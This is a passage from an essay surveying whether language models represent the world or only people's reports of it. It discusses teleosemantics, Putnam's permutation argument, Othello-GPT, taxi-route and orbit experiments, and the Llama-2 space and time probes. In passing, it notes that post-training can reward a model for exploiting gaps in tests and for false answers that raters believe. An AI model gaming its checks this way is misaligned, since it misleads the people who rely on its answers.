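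A frog that snaps at a pebble gets no food regardless of what anyone believes, but a model that gives a false answer gets its full reward if the judges believe it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects on similar grounds that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's history is connected to the world through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also argues that people can freely alter both the texts and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that the connection holds.

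These objections may also rule out ordinary human learning. A child learning Australian geography would also get full marks for a false answer that her teacher believed, but we'd normally say that what she learns is about Australia, not her teacher. The child does have an advantage over the model, because she has dealt with towns and roads herself and could one day visit Canberra. Still, dependence on other people can't by itself prevent an internal state from being about the world.

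The dispute probably has different answers for different kinds of post-training. When judges rate answers from memory, the sceptical view seems at least as good as its rival. When developers reward a model for a program that runs correctly or a proof that a checker accepts, a false answer fails even if everybody believes it. (The tests may have gaps, and then training also favours states that help the model exploit the gaps.)

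Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network that memorised every description would need far more capacity than one that worked out the situation and predicted the words from it, so training should favour the second method. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They expect training to have this effect only in limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow strict rules as game records do. The efficient method may also need to represent what writers believe, as well as the situation. For example, representing a tourist's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia helps to predict what the tourist will write next.

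If the sceptics are right, the state behind "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate whenever people believe that Canberra is the capital, even if they are all mistaken. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand it, without states directed at the world. That may be true, but the argument about truth needs states that are wrong whenever the world differs from what they represent, even if nobody has noticed.

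### Three sceptical challenges

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They argue that models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation: their internal states carry information, affect the output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They also answer three challenges to this view.

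One objection is that a language model has only read text, so it has no contact with the things it writes about. One reply is that a causal path runs from those things through people's writing to the network. The reply also uses Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. So representation doesn't require the direct contact we have with a cat in front of us. But this reply shows only that the causal path exists, which sceptics about training already accept. They question which part of the path the activations represent.

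Goldstein and Levinstein's other, better reply is that just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see, a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text. They think it unclear whether Bender and Koller's octopus could represent the catapult, because Bender and Koller don't specify what goes on inside the octopus. They also point out that the challenge doesn't apply to models that take in images. Coelho Mollo and Millière give images less weight, since a model could learn patterns in pixels without representing what the pictures show.

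Another challenge is that language models are "stochastic parrots", as Emily Bender and her colleagues called them in 2021. This is a version of the objection that a model only predicts the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that human thinking also relies on learned patterns, that models pick up abilities nobody trained them for, and that researchers have found structured states inside them. They add that representing the world may be a means to predicting words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. This is plausible, but training on a textbook from 1880 would equally reward a model for representing light as a wave in the aether, which does not exist.

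The remaining objection is that models have simply memorised a huge number of answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as memorising would predict. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could also do the new ones. Nanda and his colleagues found that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them there, and that it later lost the parts that had stored individual answers. This is convincing evidence against the claim that networks can only memorise, but it doesn't show how a chatbot arrives at any particular answer about Australia.

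Goldstein and Levinstein admit that robot vacuum cleaners may satisfy some of their conditions to a degree. They also leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, which they think would require stable dispositions to act as well as representations.

### Sharing the structure of the world

A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Structural theories say that internal states can represent things in a similar way. Internal states correspond structurally to things if we can pair each state with a thing so that a relation holds between two states exactly when some relation, not necessarily the same one, holds between the two things. For example, each of a rat's place cells is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other. Williams explains that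 the strength of the connections corresponds to how close the places are, although the cells themselves needn't be close together.

Such correspondences also exist in language models. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and his colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three text-only models with a standard chart of how people see colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. This seems a promising answer to the sceptics, because it apparently connects the models with colours they have never seen.

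But structural correspondences are far too easy to find. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world outside our minds. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that physics would then give us almost no knowledge of that world, because any collection with the right number of things has any structure you like.

Suppose three activation patterns lie in order along a line. If we know only that some relation among three things matches that order, we know only that there are three things, because a matching relation can be defined on any three. For example, suppose we pair the patterns, in order, with a spoon, the moon and Napoleon. In mathematics any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one that consists of the pairs (spoon, moon), (spoon, Napoleon) and (moon, Napoleon). This relation matches the order of the patterns perfectly.

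### Three cities, renamed

Hilary Putnam extended this result in 1981 from single structures to whole languages. Three Australian cities can illustrate it. From north to south, they are Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. We can reinterpret the words so that "Sydney" stands for Canberra, "Canberra" for Melbourne and "Melbourne" for Sydney, while "is further north than" stands for *was founded after* and "is the capital" for *hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics*. Sydney was founded in 1788, Melbourne in 1835 and Canberra in 1913, and Melbourne hosted the Olympics, so "Sydney is further north than Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" are still true under the new meanings.

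| Sentence | What it means after the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Melbourne hosted the 1956 Olympics | True | True |
| Sydney is the capital | Canberra hosted the 1956 Olympics | False | False |
| Sydney is further north than Canberra | Canberra was founded after Melbourne | True | True |
| Canberra is further north than Melbourne | Melbourne was founded after Sydney | True | True |
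| Melbourne is further north than Sydney | Sydney was founded after Canberra | False | False |

The sentences not in the table also keep their truth values. "Some city is further north than the capital" now means that some city was founded after the one that hosted the Olympics, which is true because Canberra was founded later.

The cities were chosen so that the new relations would be familiar ones, but the method always works if we allow any set of pairs as a relation. Let π be the swap, so that a name that used to stand for *x* now stands for π(*x*). For each relation R, define a new relation R* by the rule

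R*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) if and only if R(*x*, *y*).

Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "or" and "some". Putnam also showed how to choose new meanings that would keep the truth values the same however the world had turned out. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" is about cherries and trees but is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

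Likewise, structure alone doesn't determine what a network's states represent. If we know only how the states relate to one another and which combinations count as correct, they could represent the positions of three cities or the cities' ages.

### Ways to fix the subject matter

David Lewis answered Putnam in the 1980s by arguing that some relations are more natural than others and that our words stand for the natural ones, other things being equal. This rules out the relation between the spoon, the moon and Napoleon, but not *was founded after*, which is as ordinary as *is further north than*. If the sentences also covered distances and rivers, there would probably be no natural alternative for these cities. But if a network encodes only their north-south order, we can swap Sydney with Melbourne and read "further north" as "further south", and neither reading is more natural. Naturalness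 also doesn't help much in deciding whether the network represents geography or patterns in text, since both are respectable subjects of study.

Causal links do better than structure alone at settling what an internal state represents. Russell wrote to Newman that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had assumed that our perceptions are connected in space and time with the things around us. A few such connections can rule out many possible pairings. For example, there are six ways to pair three internal states with three cities. If one state is definitely connected with Canberra, two ways remain, and a second connection leaves only one.

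Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that shows something similar in a language model. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe its position. After seeing examples of only some directions, GPT-3 could name the others. It could also do this when they rotated the grids, so that the direction words no longer had their usual meanings. GPT-3's knowledge of how directions relate to one another fitted both the usual and the rotated directions, and the examples determined which it used.

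Putnam thought the appeal to causes was circular, because we could reinterpret the word "causes" along with all the others. Lewis and others replied that, on the causal theory, reference depends on causation itself, not on our word for it. This reply seems right, so a causal link can tie a state to Canberra rather than Melbourne. But the link from Canberra passes through what people write, so we still have to determine whether the state represents the city or the texts.

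Shea and many other defenders of structural theories add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that the correspondence helps explain the system's success at some task. In models of how rats plan routes, for example, place cells run through possible paths while the rat isn't walking them, and the rat finds a short way to its goal because the connections between the cells match the layout of the ground. If those connections also happened to match the layout of some other place, that correspondence wouldn't help explain the rat's success.

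Williams applies this condition to language models and finds that the correspondences in the studies aren't enough by themselves. A match between activations and colours might be a coincidence or a by-product of another match. If activations match the way people use colour words, and that use matches the colours, then the activations will also match the colours, even if only the match with the words plays a role in how the model works.

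The task determines whether a network succeeds because its internal map matches the texts or because the map matches the land, and Williams thinks post-training can add the task of giving answers that track the truth. Suppose most texts wrongly placed Canberra north of Sydney. A network would then predict the texts better if its map matched them, but it would give travellers better directions if its map matched the land. In fact, texts are nearly always right about which city is further north. Intervening on the map could show that the network uses it, but as long as the texts and the land agree, it couldn't show which match explains the network's success.

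## What counts as a world model, and tests in artificial worlds

Texts about Australia nearly always match its actual geography, and nobody has a complete list of the facts that a network's map of Australia could get right or wrong. Researchers have therefore done much of their work in artificial worlds, such as board games. A game's rules determine everything that can happen in it, and a short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves. Researchers can train a network only on lists of moves, then check whatever they find inside it against all the facts of the game.

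An artificial world doesn't separate the facts from the texts any better than the Australia example does, because every list of moves in the training data correctly records a possible game. A network that matches the records therefore also matches the game. But these experiments can show whether learning to predict sequences produces a model of the world the sequences record, and how good that model is.

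### Four grades of world model

Researchers mean different things by "world model", some much more demanding than others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tiny artificial world that makes them easy to compare. A counter starts on the leftmost of five squares in a row. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't leave the row. The state of this world is the square the counter is on. A network learns to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, such as "right, right, stay, left".

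A network could do this without representing the squares. It could work like a lookup table that stores every permitted list of moves and its possible continuations. Beckmann and Queloz recall the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", which mimics intelligence in this way. For the row of squares, the table would need 14,411 entries for lists of ten moves and more than 10^43 for lists of a hundred. Or the network could use a set of local rules, for example that a move right is impossible after four consecutive moves right. That rule is correct, but it doesn't cover "right, right, stay, right, right", which also takes the counter to the last square. A network with a model of the row would only need to keep track of the counter's position, a number from one to five.

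In the weakest sense, a network has a world model if a probe can read the state of the world from its activations. A lookup table that stored the moves themselves would pass this test if the probe were powerful enough to count them. A bag of rules can also pass if the rules that apply usually determine which square the counter is on.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, ask for more. They define world models as causal abstractions of real things and processes that preserve their structure. Let h(x) be the network's internal state for square x, and let u be the change it makes to that state when it processes a move right. The network preserves the structure of the row if, for the first four squares,

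u(h(x)) = h(x + 1).

A later version of their definition, which Mitchell (2025) quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, adds that the representation must affect behaviour. If researchers change the internal state from square 3 to square 5, the network should stop predicting moves to the right. A lookup table fails this test because it has only separate entries, with no general state for square 5. A bag of rules can pass if the rules feed into a shared state and the output depends on that state.

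Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with a question they asked GPT-4 in 2023. It correctly answered all ten times that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box is on a ball. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The physics was the same, so they suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were.

A network might use a good representation in most cases but not all. A globally coherent world model treats all lists of moves that end on the same square alike, and distinguishes between squares wherever the difference matters. Local rules tend to fail this test because two routes to the same square can trigger different rules. A complete lookup table would pass because all its entries would be right, but no network could store 10^43 entries.

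In the most demanding sense, a world model is one that a system can run offline, to evaluate decisions before acting on them. Quanta Magazine compares such a model to a "computational snow globe". In the row of squares, the system could work out before moving that three moves right lead from square 2 to square 5. A lookup table could plan only if it also stored the plans, and a bag of rules would probably go wrong over a long plan as its errors added up. Mitchell describes a related scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT. A chart of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model, also shows where the planets will be next month. Working out how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier requires a simulator that includes forces.

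The argument about truth needs at least a representation that the network uses.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known artificial world is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. So one move can change many squares, and a square's colour can depend on the whole game so far.

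In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list such as "E3, D3, C4", with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain its accuracy.

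Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. They then altered the activations until the probe output a board with one disc flipped, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on that board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

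In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient), Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. The crow starts to call out legal moves itself. The players then find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

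The comparison assumes that the seeds were already there, and Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, wasn't convinced at first. A probe as powerful as a neural network might work out the board for itself from a stored list of moves. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe was enough. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes were right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by simple addition:

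x′ = x + αd,

where x is the list of activations, d is the direction the probe had found for, say, "the opponent's disc", and α sets the size of the change. This left only 0.10 errors per position. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it works the board out. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because it would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and it has eight. In 2024 a group of student researchers, whose work Mitchell describes, found that it has many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One unit applies roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong,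 but other rules then usually correct it. Mitchell doubts that the rules would work on a ten-by-ten board, and compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by piling circles on circles.

Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of such shortcuts. From the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Yet editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and the board representation.

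A model can therefore use local rules and still have a world model. Othello-GPT uses the rules to compute the board, and the interventions show that it relies on the result. But if many partial rules produce the board, the computed board may be wrong in positions that the rules don't cover well.

Othello is also an unusually easy world to learn. Yildirim and Paul note that the network was trained on millions of games from a small domain, and that each square had its own token, whereas ordinary language has no separate token for each possible fact. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. So the result isn't limited to one small network, but these experiments don't show whether it holds outside Othello.

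### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on programs that move a simulated robot around a grid. The programs consist of commands such as "move", "turn left" and "put down a marker". Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a program and five grids, each shown before and after the program ran. The examples never included the robot's position while the program was running. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

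As the network wrote a program, probes used its activations to predict the robot's position at that point, the direction it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most powerful probe was about 82% accurate. During the second half of the network's training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

The probe itself might have computed the robot's position from the commands, as with Othello. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, so that one direction stood for another, and training a new probe to read the robot's position under the new meanings. If the activations contained only a copy of the program, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well. The new probe did worse, which suggests that the activations contained something about the robot's movements under the original meanings.

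This is good evidence that the robot's state is decodable, but not that the network uses it. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says that the experiments weren't designed to test whether it does, so the headline is stronger than his own claim. The evidence of planning is slight. The best probe read the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but someone who knew its present state could get 75.6% by guessing that it wouldn't change.

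### Two routes to the same corner

Making legal moves is a weak test of a world model. In the row of five squares, a program that always output "stay" would never make an illegal move, though it would have no information about where the counter was. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random almost always makes a legal move, because a column is hardly ever full.

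They propose a stricter test, based on a theorem about formal languages from the 1950s. Let L(s) be the set of all permitted continuations of a sequence s, however long. If two sequences s and t lead to the same state, then

L(s) = L(t).

If two sequences lead to different states, at least one continuation is possible after one sequence but not the other. A network with a coherent world model should get both this case and the case where the sequences lead to the same state right.

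Their main test used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random delays changed the length of each street, and a third from random wandering. All three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

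To test coherence, Vafa and colleagues picked two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. They also checked whether it distinguished between routes to different places. Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random, that always left the destination reachable.

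| | Shortest routes | Routes with delays | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations from the same state | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Differences between states detected | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
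| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The probe could read the current intersection from all three networks, yet a few wrong turns made the two trained on efficient routes fail. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the third network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

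Some of the low scores may come from the training data. A network trained only on efficient routes will reject many legal but pointless continuations, which lowers its score for detecting differences. The failure with detours still counts against the network, because anyone with an accurate map could find a new route after a wrong turn. The network trained on random routes is harder to judge. It failed the same-state test half the time but performed well with detours, so an incoherent model can be good enough for a fairly demanding task.

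We can treat each turn as a statement, such as "you can turn left here". Nearly all of these statements were true, even when the network that made them had nothing like a correct map of Manhattan. A high rate of true statements is therefore poor evidence of a coherent world model, at least when the questions resemble the training data.

On the same tests, the Othello network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games did well, but the one they had trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as it met a detour. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models of the time on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it allowed the same further clues only 21% of the time, and the best of the eight models did so 53% of the time.

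### Learning something new from a few examples

A person who understands a game can learn a new fact about it from a few examples. The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues turns this into a test called the inductive bias probe. (A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from limited data.)

In the row of five squares, the researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They label a small set of move lists according to the square where each one ends, and fine-tune the network on them, which means training it a little further. Then they collect its labels for new lists, and repeat the procedure with many other random labellings. If m(s) is the network's label for the list s, they measure two probabilities:

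P(m(s) = m(t)) when s and t end in the same state,

P(m(s) ≠ m(t)) when s and t end in different states.

A network that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect score on the first measure and fail the second. Two randomly labelled squares get different labels only half the time, so the researchers report scores on a scale from 0, for a network with no information about the state, to 1, for a perfect network.

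On the row of squares, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always ranked a legal move first. But it scored 0.48 for treating the same square consistently and 0.68 for telling squares apart. In Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 there, so learning to predict Othello moves hadn't made the trained one any better at learning new facts about the board.

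Vafa and colleagues think some networks instead recover just enough of the board to predict what comes next. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, many of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks also tended to generalise in the same way to different boards that allowed the same next moves.

This is compatible with the success of the linear probes on Othello-GPT. Those probes needed about 100,000 training examples, and they show that the activations encode the board state. The inductive bias probe shows which features a network most readily generalises from when it has only a few examples, so it lends some support to the worry that a network trained on text will represent the world only as far as the world affects the text.

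### Orbits without gravity

The most striking use of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit).

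They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of four other samples gave a different, equally strange formula. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

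The test may have been partly unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a list of positions contains little information about that mass, which is part of Newton's formula. That doesn't explain why the formula found in the test left out distance, or why it kept changing. But a network may not need forces to predict orbits, since Kepler predicted them without using forces.

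*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the network had failed, and the researchers changed three things about the training. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and began training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors.

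With those two changes, the network predicted orbits well but still represented ellipses rather than forces. Linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change limited the network's input to the last two positions instead of the last hundred. The probes could then read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

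A little algebra shows why this could make such a difference. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + aₙ(Δt)²,

where rₙ is the current position and aₙ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions has to add the effect of gravity, so it needs something like the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

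Liu and colleagues used a simpler world than the earlier one, with the same sun for every orbit. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network did not have to infer a mass. They also used probes but no interventions, so they did not establish whether the network used the force it encoded. Still, they showed that the same orbits can lead to different world models, depending on how much of the past a network receives as input.

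The network with the ellipses predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's model over Newton's. This does no harm for an ordinary orbit, because the prediction would have been different if the planet had followed a different path. But if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, an ellipse fitted to the earlier orbit would give the wrong answer.

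### A correct model without understanding

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) define a world model as a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that a network with a flawless world model might still not understand the domain, because understanding does not consist in having a world model. They do not claim that AI models can't understand anything.

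Their first example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals and do calculations. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. A certain domino falls if the machine finds a divisor, but for 641 it never does. Someone with a model that tracked every domino could explain this by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either, and so on back to the start. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a state of any domino.

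Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each step is correct. Until they know why, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi cite Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi also discuss Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following Karl Popper, they argue that someone could picture the jumps perfectly and still not understand the theory if they didn't know that Bohr proposed it to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

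One could reply that a world model may also contain abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any state we like, the idea of a world model explains nothing, because we have put the understanding into the states ourselves. This is a fair answer to someone who adds states only after a model has failed. But researchers can also name a state in advance and look for it, as they did with the Othello board. They could train a network on records of falling dominoes, probe it for a state that represents whether the number is prime, and change that state to see whether the predictions change.

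A model can make many true statements without this kind of understanding. A model that tracked only the dominoes would correctly predict that the last one stays up for 641 and falls for 642. If someone rearranged the dominoes, its prediction would change accordingly. But it would have no basis for the general claim that the last domino stays up for every prime number.

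## Whether models trained on ordinary text represent the world or people's reports of it

Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in legal games, but ordinary text contains mistakes. Toronto, for example, is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, but most people in a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Stevens and Coupe placed it to the north, probably because Canada is mostly north of the United States (recounted in Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024, *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*). If a language model has an internal map with both cities on it, the map might show where they are or where people think they are.

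### Three answers

In a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument that models represent the world itself. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that a network trained on text has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress its statistical correlations really well, even though it may seem to learn only the correlations. The text, he says, "is actually a projection of the world", and the network's representation becomes more detailed as its predictions improve. He gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A reader who can predict the name must have followed the clues. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he said that predicting the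 next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

The novel shows that prediction can require more than a feel for common phrases. But the murder is fictional, so the reader has understood a story and perhaps its author. The word "projection" also suggests a difficulty that Sutskever doesn't discuss. A cylinder can cast the same round shadow as a ball, so even a perfect record of the shadow may not reveal which object cast it. The process that produces text also includes people, as Sutskever acknowledges when he lists their "hopes, dreams and motivations" among the things a network learns about, and that list should also include their mistakes about Toronto.

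On a second answer, models represent what people believe and report. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) defends a view close to this one. It argues that people build their world models by perceiving and acting, then express them in language, and that a network can acquire part of a finished model from the language alone. The model's connection to the world is therefore real but indirect. (The philosophical argument that fine-tuning directs a network's states at human beliefs leads to a similar conclusion.)

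The paper relies heavily on the idea that similar behaviour indicates similar internal models, but the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes give some reason to doubt this. One of its examples also seems to count against the view that models merely absorb people's beliefs. On BrainBench, a test of predicting the outcomes of neuroscience studies, language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. This 18-point lead is hard to explain if the models only copied the experts, but they may have pooled the findings of thousands of papers, more than any one expert has read. Condorcet's theorem shows that pooled reports can be more accurate than the people who make them.

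Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives a third answer. He treats a language model as philosophers of science treat a scientific model or a city map, as something people use to learn about something else. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone misuses it to navigate Brussels. Ruyant thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they take a chatbot's output as a direct description of the world. He argues that a language model represents a class of suitable texts defined by its makers, who remove insults, duplicates and pages that don't resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia, then fine-tune the model to write like a helpful assistant. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. He regards the conversation as fiction, though people may use it to do real things.

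One of Ruyant's reasons is that many tokens are fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for parts of anything in the world. This doesn't seem decisive, since the letters in a printed atlas don't stand for parts of cities either, yet the atlas is about cities. The comparison with Lisbon is also doubtful, because a map of Lisbon is useless in Brussels, whereas a chatbot's directions to the Grand-Place are probably right. But Ruyant is asking what the model as a whole stands for, given how people make and use it. He could accept that a network which represents suitable texts also contains a map of Belgium, if the map helps the network produce those texts.

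For places that everybody puts in the right position, the three answers predict the same internal map. Their predictions differ for Toronto:

| What the model represents | Where its map should put Toronto |
|---|---|
| The world | South of Portland, if the texts contain enough evidence |
| What people believe and report | North of Portland, if most people who write about it think so |
| Texts that the makers count as suitable | Wherever those texts put it |

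A network might also contain more than one map. It has to predict both atlases and casual remarks, and the two sometimes disagree.

### Maps and dates inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with places in the United States and New York, works of art and newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token. Then they trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from those activations, and tested them on names and headlines left out of training.

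| What the probe predicts | R², smallest model (7 billion parameters) | R², largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of newspaper headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

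More powerful probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity varied with location or date, and they concluded from some simple interventions on neurons that the model uses these features. They described the results as evidence of the "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also pointed out how a probe could score well without any map in the network. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in. The probe could learn from its own training examples that French places are at about 46 degrees north and Kenyan ones near the equator, and so supply the geography itself. A small invented example shows how well this would work. Four towns lie at latitudes 10, 12, 50 and 52, the first two in one country and the others in another. A probe that guesses each country's average, 11 or 51, makes an error of one degree each time. R² compares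 the squared errors with those from always guessing the overall average, 31:

R² = 1 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (21² + 19² + 19² + 21²) ≈ 0.998.

The score is nearly perfect, although the probe can't tell which of two towns in the same country is further north.

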